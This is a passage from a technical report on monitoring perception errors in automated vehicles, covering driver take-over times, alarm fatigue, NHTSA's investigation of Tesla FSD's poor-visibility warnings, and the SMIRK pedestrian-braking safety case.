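Trust may also depend on the graphics as much as on the car's performance. *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021) reports a virtual reality experiment with 20 people in which all four designs raised trust by similar amounts compared with no display. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022), people who disliked a visualisation also judged the car's abilities to be worse.

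Adding information to these displays can also increase mental effort. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which showing the car's planned path increased trust, but showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load.

Neither the overlay in Ulm nor the one in the three-day study showed a quality estimate for each segment. A confident false label had the same colour as a correct one. A missed pedestrian had no colour, so a person could notice the omission only if they were already looking at the pedestrian. An overlay could outline low-rated segments, but MetaSeg would have flagged 21 of them in every image with the stronger network, which would cover the view in warnings.

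### How long drivers take to respond

Once the driver has to act, the important measure is take-over time, which runs from the request to take over, or from the critical event if there is no request, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean take-over times in these studies averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

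In comparisons within individual studies, holding a device such as a phone delayed drivers' takeovers by an average of 1.33 seconds, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers were about 1 second faster the second time they had to take over. In a few comparisons, drivers took over 1.41 seconds faster when the request included sound or vibration than when it was purely visual, so a silent bar may work as a display but is a poor alarm.

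In the earlier stopping-distance example, the flagged region was 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). In the average take-over time, the car covers

13.9 × 2.72 = 38 metres

That leaves the car 2 metres to brake, but it needs 16. The table gives the result for several groups of studies, assuming the car keeps its speed until the driver takes over and then brakes at 6 m/s².

| Condition | Mean take-over time | Distance covered before braking | Speed at the obstacle |
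|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 2.72 s | 38 m | 46 km/h |
| Urgent situations | 2.25 s | 31 m | 34 km/h |
| Level 2 automation | 2.14 s | 30 m | 30 km/h |
| Handheld device | 3.61 s | Obstacle reached first | 50 km/h |

To stop in time, the driver would have to start braking within 1.7 seconds, which some people can do. An earlier review cited by Zhang and colleagues found a mean take-over time of 1.14 seconds in experiments that gave drivers 3 seconds to respond, about as long as the car would take to reach this obstacle. A driver who started braking that quickly would stop 8 metres short of it.

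A manufacturer should not count on such fast responses. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars, and most tested the same people under several conditions, which tends to shorten response times. The published means also leave out drivers who did not respond. Collisions depend on the slowest drivers, and a driver's first movement may be quick but wrong.

Two other reviews cited by Zhang and colleagues looked at how much warning drivers need. One considered less than 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and the other considered 10 seconds adequate. At 50 km/h, a car travels 97 metres in 7 seconds and 139 metres in 10. Scaling the pedestrian heights calculated by Feifel and colleagues suggests that a person 97 metres away would be about 40 pixels tall in a Cityscapes image. To give that much warning, a camera monitor would have to reliably flag a segment while it was still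 small and had appeared in few earlier frames.

A flag on a nearby obstacle has to go to the planner, because the planner can start braking while the driver is still reacting. Handing over to the driver is more realistic when the difficulty builds slowly, as when fog thickens over several minutes. A display can then prepare the driver before the system requests a takeover.

### False alarms and alarm fatigue

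Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, to alarms that have often been false. By the rough estimate given earlier, the unknown-obstacle detector tested on LostAndFound would raise 430 false alarms an hour. If the car sounded every one, the driver would hear a false alarm about every eight seconds.

Suppose a much better monitor raises only one false alarm an hour, and the driver needs to intervene once every 1,000 hours. The driver would get about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. If they dismissed every alarm without looking, they would be right 99.9% of the time.

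The display experiments offer some indirect evidence that people learn to ignore warnings. In the study by Gerber and colleagues, the group that saw only the bars was slower than the other groups to look at things that mattered on the road, and the difference grew during the drive. Near the end, this group looked up late when a pedestrian seemed about to step into the road. The bars, which were based on specialists' ratings, had risen in traffic that the simulated car then handled without trouble, so participants had little reason to keep checking.

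False detections may also damage trust in correct ones. Jansen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Woide and colleagues, who found that information about detected vehicles builds trust only if people can check it against the street. Showing vehicles that weren't there undermined trust. False-positive segments in an overlay would do the same, although some loss of trust is appropriate if the system often makes such errors.

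The faster second takeovers in the meta-analysis don't contradict this, because those drivers were practising a response they needed. An experiment on alarm fatigue would have to mix many false alarms with a few real hazards over weeks of driving, and measure whether responses slowed.

A manufacturer can reduce the problem by showing moderate uncertainty silently and sounding an alarm only when the driver must act and still has time to. However, raising fewer alarms also means missing more real hazards, and a US investigation of Tesla's poor-visibility alerts concerns missing warnings.

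### Remote assistance in driverless fleets

A driverless car has nobody on board to warn, but it can send a question to staff elsewhere. This is called remote assistance. A staff member answers, and the car still controls its own path and speed. SAE International's taxonomy distinguishes this from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes from a distance.

Suppose a car stops in front of a heap of wet leaves that its obstacle detector has flagged. It sends the camera image to a person to check whether the heap is safe to drive over. The person recognises the leaves and confirms that it is. The planner then checks for traffic, and the car drives on slowly. If a child runs out at that moment, the car has to brake by itself.

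Remote assistance may take many seconds, so it can't prevent a collision with an obstacle 40 metres ahead. The car must already have slowed down or stopped. Remote assistance is useful for recovering from a false alarm.

Remote staff could suffer from alarm fatigue too. If a car sent all 430 false alarms an hour and each took 30 seconds to answer, an hour of driving would require about 3.6 hours of staff time. The car should therefore contact them only when their answer would change what it does, for example when it would otherwise stay stopped. A segment quality estimate could mark the doubtful region so staff wouldn't have to search the whole image.

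*How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* describes two user studies of segmented video, which uses few colours and can therefore be sent as smaller files. This could reduce delays for someone controlling a vehicle remotely, but segmented video also repeats the network's mistakes. If the network has labelled a pedestrian as road, the operator sees only road, so they need the original camera image to judge a flagged region.

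## Tesla's degraded-visibility warnings: a US defect investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road at all times. FSD uses only cameras to view the road ahead. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software that is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. The US road safety agency NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system.

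Tesla's degraded-visibility software is a kind of monitor, since it has to judge a camera system's reliability without ground truth, and it runs in customers' cars on public roads. NHTSA has been investigating Tesla since October 2024 because of crashes in glare, fog and dust. The agency has raised concerns but has not found a defect, and Tesla has asked it to keep the company's detailed answers confidential.

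### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. Its opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of poor visibility with FSD on. In one, the car hit and killed a pedestrian.

On 18 March 2026, the agency closed that evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002. The new summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), has the same title as the earlier one but describes a changed case.

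| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Latest model year | 2024 | 2026 |
| Alleged problem | The system does not react appropriately to poor visibility | The system does not detect its degraded state and warn the driver appropriately |

The alleged problem changed from how the car drives in fog to whether its software detects that the cameras can't see well enough. A car could do well on one and badly on the other, for example by warning the driver promptly but continuing at full speed. The vehicle count includes every car with FSD, whether or not it is known to have failed.

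NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall, as Just Auto explains. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the agency typically completes such an analysis within 18 months, which here would be by September 2027. NHTSA can also close the case without a recall.

NHTSA learned of seven of the nine crashes from mandatory crash reports or the media, and of the other two from Tesla. None came to its attention through an owner's complaint, whereas its inquiry into unexpected braking drew thousands of reports. Drivers notice when a car brakes for no reason, but they usually don't notice a missing warning unless the car crashes. The number of crashes is therefore a poor guide to how often the software fails, and NHTSA has not published how often the software warned drivers correctly.

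The true number of crashes may also be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from identifying FSD crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is reviewing six more incidents. *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) describes the agency's separate, ongoing audit of Tesla crash reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes.

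The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. The timing suggests a connection, but NHTSA does not state one.

### Missing and late warnings

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect common road conditions that impaired the cameras or gave an alert only immediately before the crash. NHTSA also found additional crashes in Tesla's answers that happened in similar conditions, where the system missed the problem or left the driver too little time to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Electrek says this of all the crashes, but the agency says it directly after describing the additional ones, and the fatal crash involved a pedestrian.

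If that account is right, the perception software and its monitor failed together, which is more dangerous for a driver than either failing alone. Suppose a network misses the car ahead in one of every 1,000 encounters in dust, and the monitor fails to detect the dust in one of every ten. If the two failures were independent, the network would miss a car with no warning to the driver once in 10,000 encounters. If the monitor failed whenever the network did, this would happen once in 1,000 encounters, as often as with no monitor at all. The failures are likely to coincide when the network and the monitor depend on the same washed-out image.

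According to Tesla's analysis, its update may have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time. An earlier alert might only have reduced the speed of impact rather than prevented the crash. The warning system is suspected of failing in all nine incidents, so they can't show how well the update works in ordinary driving. But such cases are the obvious first test of a fix, and Tesla apparently claims no effect on six of them.

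In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Its concerns cover both the original and the updated software.

### Tesla's position

EcoloAuto's *L'enquête de la NHTSA sur le FSD de Tesla*, citing Reuters, reports that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment in March. Tesla's position has to be assembled from its public statements, manuals and letters to the agency.

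Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended the move to cameras alone. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which he wrote that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio, and that people also drive with eyes and a neural network. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which he accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time, which Electrek, a strong critic of Tesla, disputes.

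Musk's argument has some force, because a second sensor that often detects obstacles that aren't there can cause needless braking when the software trusts it over the camera. But radar is most useful when the camera has almost no signal, which is a small part of all driving. Cameras alone could therefore perform better on average across every kilometre even if radar would have prevented most of the crashes in fog. The complaints about unexpected braking also partly coincided with the switch away from radar, which is hard to reconcile with radar being the main source of false signals.

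During the investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency says the document appears relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The document isn't public. Electrek infers from its title that Tesla knew radar would catch hazards that cameras miss, but the document could also record an argument that Tesla's engineers considered and rejected.

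NHTSA notes that on an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The agency has asked for a technical description and test results. Even if the claim is correct, it covers only glare. Fog and dust scatter or block light before it reaches the camera, so better processing inside the camera can't fully restore the missing detail.

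A third defence is that the driver is responsible. In a 2025 email to Tesla, Topka, who heads NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, cites the company's owner's manuals, which tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive whenever FSD is on. An attentive driver will usually notice fog without an alert, but can't see how well the cameras are performing. A sun visor may shade the driver's eyes while the sun shines straight into a lens, and FSD may have driven through similar haze the day before without trouble.

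In its letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency also lists 15 public statements and asks whether each matches what the system can do. In one, Tesla said that FSD could drive in whiteout conditions. In another, Musk replied to a post with a video describing FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight, and said it could operate in all conditions. Drivers who believe such statements will take the absence of a warning as a sign that the cameras have a clear enough view.

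Outsiders can't check most of Tesla's evidence, though NHTSA's investigators can still use it. Tesla argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that releasing its answers would help competitors and could let others smear its brand, and it asked for confidentiality "in perpetuity". A 2025 response was entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers data on 22 crash reports, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), made nine days before the upgrade, covers data on eight more.

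### The evidence NHTSA requested

The July letter contains 24 requests. It sets no pass mark, so it isn't a safety standard, but together the requests make a good list of what the maker of any visibility monitor should be able to show. These bear most directly on the warnings:

| Request | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | How Tesla defines "regressions", a measure it uses internally, and comparisons between software versions |
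| 7 | Which conditions the system recognises, which it can't, and how long each step takes |
| 8 | The greatest distances at which it detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
| 13 | Each alert's trigger, confidence threshold and form, and whether the driver can dismiss it |
| 14 | The reasons for each change to the alerts |
| 15 | The size and content of the datasets, error counts and thresholds |
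| 16 | Changes made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and their side effects |

In its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA asked how each warning conveys the system's confidence in its ability to drive. NHTSA went further in its 2026 letter and asked for the number at which each alert goes off. This wording implies that Tesla's alerts depend on a confidence value, which the public documents do not confirm.

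### Error counts and thresholds

Request 15 is for the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. A true positive is an alert when vision is degraded, and a false negative is a missing alert. The example below, with invented numbers, shows why all four counts are necessary. In it, the detector gives each of 10,000 short clips a degradation score from 0 to 1, and 200 of the clips are degraded.

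| | Alert above 0.5 | Alert above 0.8 | Never alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 180 | 140 | 0 |
| False negatives | 20 | 60 | 200 |
| False positives | 490 | 98 | 0 |
| True negatives | 9,310 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes four fifths of the false alarms and triples the number of missed alerts, yet accuracy improves. A detector that never gave an alert would also be more accurate than the one with the 0.5 threshold. A manufacturer that published only accuracy figures could make a worse detector look better.

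Request 16 concerns the same trade-off in braking. NHTSA asks whether FSD updates since April 2023 that reduced false detections and false braking in poor visibility also changed the number of real hazards detected. It had closed its inquiry into unexpected braking three days before it sent the letter, though it does not link the two cases. The drop in complaints about such braking is an improvement only if the system hasn't started to miss more hazards, which a count of complaints can't show.

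The agency also wants the number of training, validation and test examples that show fog, glare and airborne dust. In the first column of the table, the detector catches 90% of the degraded clips. If 190 of the 200 clips show glare and 10 show dust, it could reach that rate by catching 180 glare clips and no dust clips, so a high overall rate wouldn't show whether it can detect dust. NHTSA also asks for ten examples of every condition that triggers the software and requires Tesla to choose them at random, so the company can't pick the clearest ones.

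To produce these counts, someone has to decide which clips show reduced visibility. NHTSA defines this as a condition that the vehicle can't clear and that keeps the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Rain that the wipers clear generally doesn't count. Thin haze doesn't count either if the software still recognises every car, so whoever labels the clips has to compare the software's output with what was really on the road, not just look for fog. Researchers make the same comparison when they score a segment quality estimate.

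Under the 2024 letter, a crash counted if FSD had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The 2026 letter shortens this to 15 seconds. It also explicitly includes visibility problems that investigators identify only afterwards, even if neither the car nor the driver reported them.

### Seconds from dust to alert

In request 7, NHTSA asks about each condition in which FSD hands control back: how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long the system stays on after the alert. An alert just before impact could result from slow recognition or from a long delay after recognition, which have different remedies.

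In this example, a car is travelling at 108 km/h (30 m/s) when a cloud of dust comes into view 240 metres ahead. A stationary car is hidden 50 metres inside the cloud. The last row uses the average take-over time from the driver studies, 2.72 seconds.

| Event | Time | Distance to the stationary car |
|---|---|---|
| Dust comes into view | 0 s | 290 m |
| Software recognises the dust | 4.0 s | 170 m |
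| Alert appears | 5.0 s | 140 m |
| Driver starts to brake | 7.7 s | 58 m |

Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 75 metres to stop, so it hits the stationary car at about 51 km/h. The alert comes more than five seconds before the impact, but too late to prevent it. If the software detected the dust one second sooner, the car would stop 13 metres short of the stationary car.

In request 8, NHTSA asks for both the detection distance and the classification distance in each condition, because a system may detect that something is ahead before it can tell what it is. A planner could use these distances to choose a speed. If fog limits detection to 50 metres, a car that brakes by itself after half a second can travel at up to 78 km/h and still stop in time, but the limit is 47 km/h if the car relies on an average driver to respond to an alert. A good warning system would therefore also slow the car.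 In request 7, NHTSA asks whether FSD brakes, slows or steers at or before the handover.

### A yellow alert without a chime

In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks Tesla to explain the change and provide any study of how it affected safety and drivers' ability to respond.

A silent yellow message suits an early alert that is often unnecessary, because it adds less to alarm fatigue. But NHTSA describes alerts that came immediately before a crash, and a silent message is a poor choice at that point. Sound or vibration saved 1.41 seconds in the take-over studies, and a car at 108 km/h travels 42 metres in that time.

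The change can't have contributed to the fatal crash, which happened in 2023. The agency does not say whether any of the other cars had the softer alert. The counts in request 15 would help to judge the decision, because many false alarms would call for a quieter alert or, better, a more accurate detector.

### Segment ratings in glare

None of the public documents shows that Tesla estimates the quality of individual segments. NHTSA asks Tesla to explain how the software identifies an obscured camera view, and mentions confidence scores and sensor status monitoring as possible methods. The case therefore tests more broadly whether a camera system can judge its own reliability, and we can't use it to determine how well MetaSeg or a similar method would have worked.

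Rating regions separately could help detect glare. A patch of glare 300 pixels wide and 200 high covers only 3% of a two-megapixel image, but it could easily hide a car 60 metres ahead, which would be about 70 pixels wide in a Cityscapes image. If dispersion rises from 0.05 to 0.90 within the glare, the average over the whole image rises to only 0.076. Thin fog that raises dispersion to 0.10 everywhere would give a higher average, so a monitor with one threshold for the whole image could warn about the fog and miss the glare.

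A low rating for the glare patch would also let the planner determine whether the patch covers the car's own lane or only a building. Knowing the location helps the driver less, because the right response to any serious loss of camera vision is to look up and take over.

This works only if the network is uncertain about the patch. It may instead make a confident error, as networks did in the bad-weather tests, and label the white area as sky. Checking directly for large overexposed areas would be simpler and wouldn't depend on the network's confidence.

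Rating segments can't reveal a vehicle hidden by glare. If FSD never detected the vehicle ahead, there is no segment to rate and no earlier position to go by, so only another sensor or camera angle could help. If FSD detected the vehicle and then lost track of it, the earlier frames are evidence that it is still there, because a car that was 60 metres ahead and getting closer can't vanish from the middle of the lane. The tracking method of Maag and colleagues already searches for vanished segments near their expected positions. A developer could extend it to raise a flag when a large segment disappears without reaching the edge of the image or passing behind something.

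Fog over the whole scene would lower segment ratings almost everywhere, producing dozens of flags with the same cause. A single estimate of how far the cameras can see would be more useful to the planner and the driver.

### Tesla's response and later events

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. On 5 August it asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, and the next day the agency extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). They include the requests about the alert thresholds, the side effects of reducing false braking, the crash data and the material on "Radar Saves Us". Answers about the error counts, the time intervals and the reasons for the softer alert were still due in August.

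A limited search found no public version of either set of answers, no recall and no decision to close the case. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a Tesla hit a police car on 13 October 2026, describes the investigation as ongoing. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators have not confirmed that the system was active or that visibility played a part.

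On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the opening summary of a separate inquiry into whether the vehicles meet federal standards, notes that they lack conventional controls such as a steering wheel and a brake pedal. A warning to the driver is therefore no use, and if the cameras lose sight of the road, the car has to detect this and slow down or stop by itself. The summary does not discuss how Cybercabs handle glare or fog.

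## SMIRK: a published safety case with a perception monitor

Most of Tesla's evidence is confidential, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) published the code, images and complete safety argument for a much simpler system. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. A camera network looks for pedestrians, and a monitor rejects detections that don't resemble the training images.

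SMIRK draws boxes around pedestrians rather than labeling pixels, so its results can't show how well a segment monitor would work. But the developer of a segment monitor would have to make the same kind of safety argument, and SMIRK gives an idea of how much evidence that takes, even for an empty road in perfect weather.

### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a broad claim into narrower ones until tests or other evidence can support each one directly.

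A safety case might claim, for example, that a car doesn't brake for traffic cones. The argument could be that a monitor rejects every object that doesn't look like a person, and that the car can't brake for a rejected object. Tests with cones would support the first part, and a check of the software would support the second. If all the tests took place in daylight, they wouldn't support the claim at night, no matter how many there were.

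Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine-learning components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. The table shows the main evidence for SMIRK at each stage.

| Stage | What the developer must show | SMIRK's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Which safety requirements apply to the network | A hazard analysis workshop |
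| Requirements | The network's own requirements follow from these | A formal inspection by reviewers from several companies |
| Data | The images are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Scripts that generate the images, and automatic checks |
| Learning | The trained network meets its requirements | Internal tests on 139,526 images |
| Verification | It also meets them on images its developers never used | Tests by a separate company on 208,884 images |
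| Deployment | It still meets them as part of the car | Simulated drives |

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. It takes as given the requirements for the whole system, including the acceptable level of risk. A complete AMLAS case can therefore show that a network meets its requirements, but not that those requirements make the car safe enough.

### An empty road with one pedestrian

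SMIRK's operating conditions are deliberately easy. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road with clear markings, in clear daylight, with the sun overhead and clean sensors. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. The pedestrian must be upright, so someone who has fallen onto the road is outside the safety case.

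The hazard analysis found two ways SMIRK could cause harm. It could miss a pedestrian, which carries a high risk of death, although the driver is still driving and can brake. It could also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. They rated ghost braking as less severe but almost impossible for the driver to counteract. Tesla drivers could usually override unexpected braking with the accelerator, but their cars slowed only partly, whereas SMIRK always brakes with full force.

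The team used these hazards to derive limits on missed pedestrians, false positives, position errors and processing time. The main limit requires 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres. The figure comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team checked in the simulator that it was good enough for SMIRK. The published case doesn't derive the figure from an acceptable number of collisions, so we can't tell how safe a system that just meets the limit would be.

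### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK makes its decision in five steps:

1. Radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to a collision. If it is less than 4 seconds, which at 70 km/h means closer than 78 metres, the software continues.
2. YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, the monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
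4. A set of simple rules excludes the physically impossible, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. The car brakes.

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It compresses the area around the detection into 1,024 numbers, which is enough to rebuild images similar to its training data well, but not unfamiliar ones. The monitor averages the squared differences between the original and rebuilt pixels, and rejects the detection if the average exceeds 0.004. Suppose the area has only two pixels, with values of 0.50 and 0.60. If the autoencoder rebuilds them as 0.52 and 0.55, the average is (0.0004 + 0.0025) / 2 = 0.00145 and the monitor accepts the detection. If it rebuilds them as 0.60 and 0.50, the average is 0.01 and the monitor rejects the detection.

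The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image, but the background obscured the differences between pedestrians and other objects. Averaging uncertainty over an entire street scene causes the same problem. Cropping the autoencoder's input to the detection solved it, except at close range, where the monitor couldn't reliably distinguish a cylinder from a person. The team therefore switched the monitor off for objects less than 10 metres away.

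Like MetaSeg, SMIRK's monitor checks only what has already been detected, so it can't recover a pedestrian whom the detector missed. But a low segment rating from MetaSeg would normally make a planner more careful, whereas a rejection by SMIRK's monitor prevents the car from braking for that object. Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the approach, so a pedestrian wrongly rejected in the first frame stays ignored even if the camera gets a clearer view half a second later.

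### The road worker the monitor rejected

The simulator offered eight pedestrian figures and five basic shapes, such as cones and cubes. The team trained the detector and the monitor on three figures in casual or business clothes, with a cylinder as the only counterexample. The separate company then tested both on a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids. The table shows results within 80 metres, except for the second row, which covers the nearest 50.

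| | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, as a share of all images | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, as a share of all images | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per 100 images | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone raised too many false positives. The monitor cut them from 330 to 23, and nearly all of those it removed were basic shapes, as intended. But it also rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, which raised misses from 210 to 2,972. On average, the system lost nine correct detections for every false positive it avoided. All the lost detections were within 50 metres of the car, since the number of detections beyond that distance didn't change.

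In the published breakdown of the monitor's rejections by pedestrian type, the construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 lost detections, the child for 203 and the businesswoman for 13. Borg and colleagues discuss the weaker results for children but not those for the worker. The monitor probably rejected the worker as unfamiliar because nobody in the training images wore work clothes. In a real car, such a monitor could prevent emergency braking for road workers, who are often on foot in the road.

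In the developers' own tests, which used two other figures in casual and business-casual clothes, the monitor added only 20 misses within 80 metres. The problem appeared only in the independent tests, which is a strong argument for having them.

The limits for five-image sequences also contradict each other. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the tests used a limit of 3%. With the monitor, SMIRK had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, so it passes the test but fails the written requirement. One limit is presumably a mistake, and anyone reusing the safety case would need to find out which.

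The 158,066 test images within 80 metres show only three people, at many distances and angles. For judging how the monitor handles new people, the sample size is closer to three, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The monitor often rejected one of the three.

### Simulated drives and known gaps

In the last stage, the team tested the whole system in the simulator, with 25 drives towards a pedestrian and 13 towards a basic shape. They repeated the drives with random changes of up to 10% in distances, speeds and other values. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. The median time to process an image was 22 milliseconds, and the longest was 52.

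With SMIRK, the car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 original drives, because the pedestrian started too close. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at 58 km/h, almost its original speed. The first collision implies average braking of at least 3.7 m/s². Braking at that rate for one second would have cut the car's speed by about 13 km/h in the other drive. The car slowed so little there that the radar may have reported the pedestrian late. The test would not have counted this as a delay, because it measured time from the radar's first report.

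Even a perfect result in 50 pedestrian drives supports only a modest conclusion, because if SMIRK failed to brake in 5.8% of such situations, it would still have a 5% chance of passing all 50. This calculation assumes the drives are independent random samples, but the team chose them to cover combinations of speed, distance and direction.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge several other gaps:

- The simulator shows only what its scripts add, so the detector and monitor saw very few things that weren't pedestrians. A real road has dogs, bins, posters of people and much more.
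- All pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all basic shapes shared another, simpler one. More realistic signatures might have changed the results.
- People partly outside the image were harder to detect. The detector missed 16% of them, and the monitor raised this to 22%.
- The team did not systematically analyse which parts of the argument would still apply to a real car, and it states that nobody should use SMIRK in one.

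The safety case covers the monitor's response to unfamiliar objects. When the monitor rejects a detection, SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver. This is a reasonable fallback for a Level 1 system, in which the driver controls the car throughout, but it would not work in a Cybercab, which has no driver. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a safety case with a human fallback must also allow for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

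### The same argument for a segment monitor

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use MetaSeg in a driverless car that travels at up to 50 km/h on city streets, in dry weather and daylight. The top claim of the safety case could be that segmentation errors cause serious collisions no more often than an agreed limit allows. The manufacturer would have to support five narrower claims.

1. **The list of hazardous errors is complete.** A false "person" segment on a distant wall is harmless, but one in the car's lane can cause hard braking. A hazard analysis would have to combine the type of error with the object's class, position and speed and with the car's path. The MetaSeg tests count every segment equally, so they don't provide this. The list must also include missed pedestrians, whom only another detector could find.

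2. **The monitor flags a sufficient share of these errors.** The evidence would be tests on new images from the stated operating conditions, with the flagging threshold fixed in advance. With the stronger network, MetaSeg caught 60% of false-positive segments on Cityscapes. No comparable figure exists for hazardous errors alone.

3. **The flag comes early enough.** At 50 km/h, an automatic response needs about 23 metres to stop the car, so tests would have to record how far away each hazardous error was when the monitor first flagged it. The MetaSeg results are for separate images or short video histories and don't include this distance.

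4. **The vehicle responds to the flag as planned.** This requires closed-loop tests with the real monitor, including its mistakes. The tests of planning methods in simulators used other kinds of uncertainty, or alternative scenes that were nearly correct.

5. **The response is itself safe.** The manufacturer would have to measure how often false alarms make the car slow down, how hard it brakes, and what happens to the traffic behind. SMIRK's road worker shows that the opposite response, ignoring the object, needs the same scrutiny.

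The fifth claim can decide whether the monitor is worth having. Suppose hazardous errors would cause one collision every 100,000 km without the monitor, and the monitor prevents 60% of these collisions but brakes unnecessarily once every 100 km, or 1,000 times over the same distance. If one in 10,000 unnecessary brakings leads to a rear-end collision, the monitor prevents 0.6 collisions and causes 0.1. At one in 1,000, it still prevents 0.6 but causes 1. These numbers are invented, but a manufacturer would need real ones, and the published studies of segment ratings don't provide them.

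All five claims also rest on evidence that applies only in dry daylight, so when it starts to rain, the car has to detect this and slow down, stop or hand over control. That needs its own detector and tests.

### Why the failure rates don't simply multiply

A monitor that catches 60% of failures misses 40%, so it cuts the rate of undetected failures by a factor of 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. If the network makes a hazardous error once every 1,000 km, an undetected one occurs every 2,500 km. This improvement is useful but far too small to make an unreliable network safe.

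If the monitor has a 40% chance of missing an error in one image, its chance of missing that error throughout an approach could remain close to 40%, because consecutive images tend to share the same error. A car that approaches an obstacle for 1.2 seconds takes 12 images. If the misses were independent, the monitor would miss the error in all 12 only 0.4¹² of the time, or about once in 60,000 approaches.

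The same mistake can occur with average rates. In this invented example, the car drives in fog 10% of the time:

| | Clear weather | Fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of driving | 90% | 10% | |
| Network errors per 1,000 scenes | 1 | 20 | 2.9 |
| Errors the monitor would miss | 40% | 80% | 44% |

Treating the conditions separately gives the correct rate, 0.9 × 1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 20 × 0.8 = 2.0 undetected errors per 1,000 scenes. Multiplying the averages gives 2.9 × 0.44 = 1.3, which is too low because most of the errors occur in fog, where the monitor is weakest.

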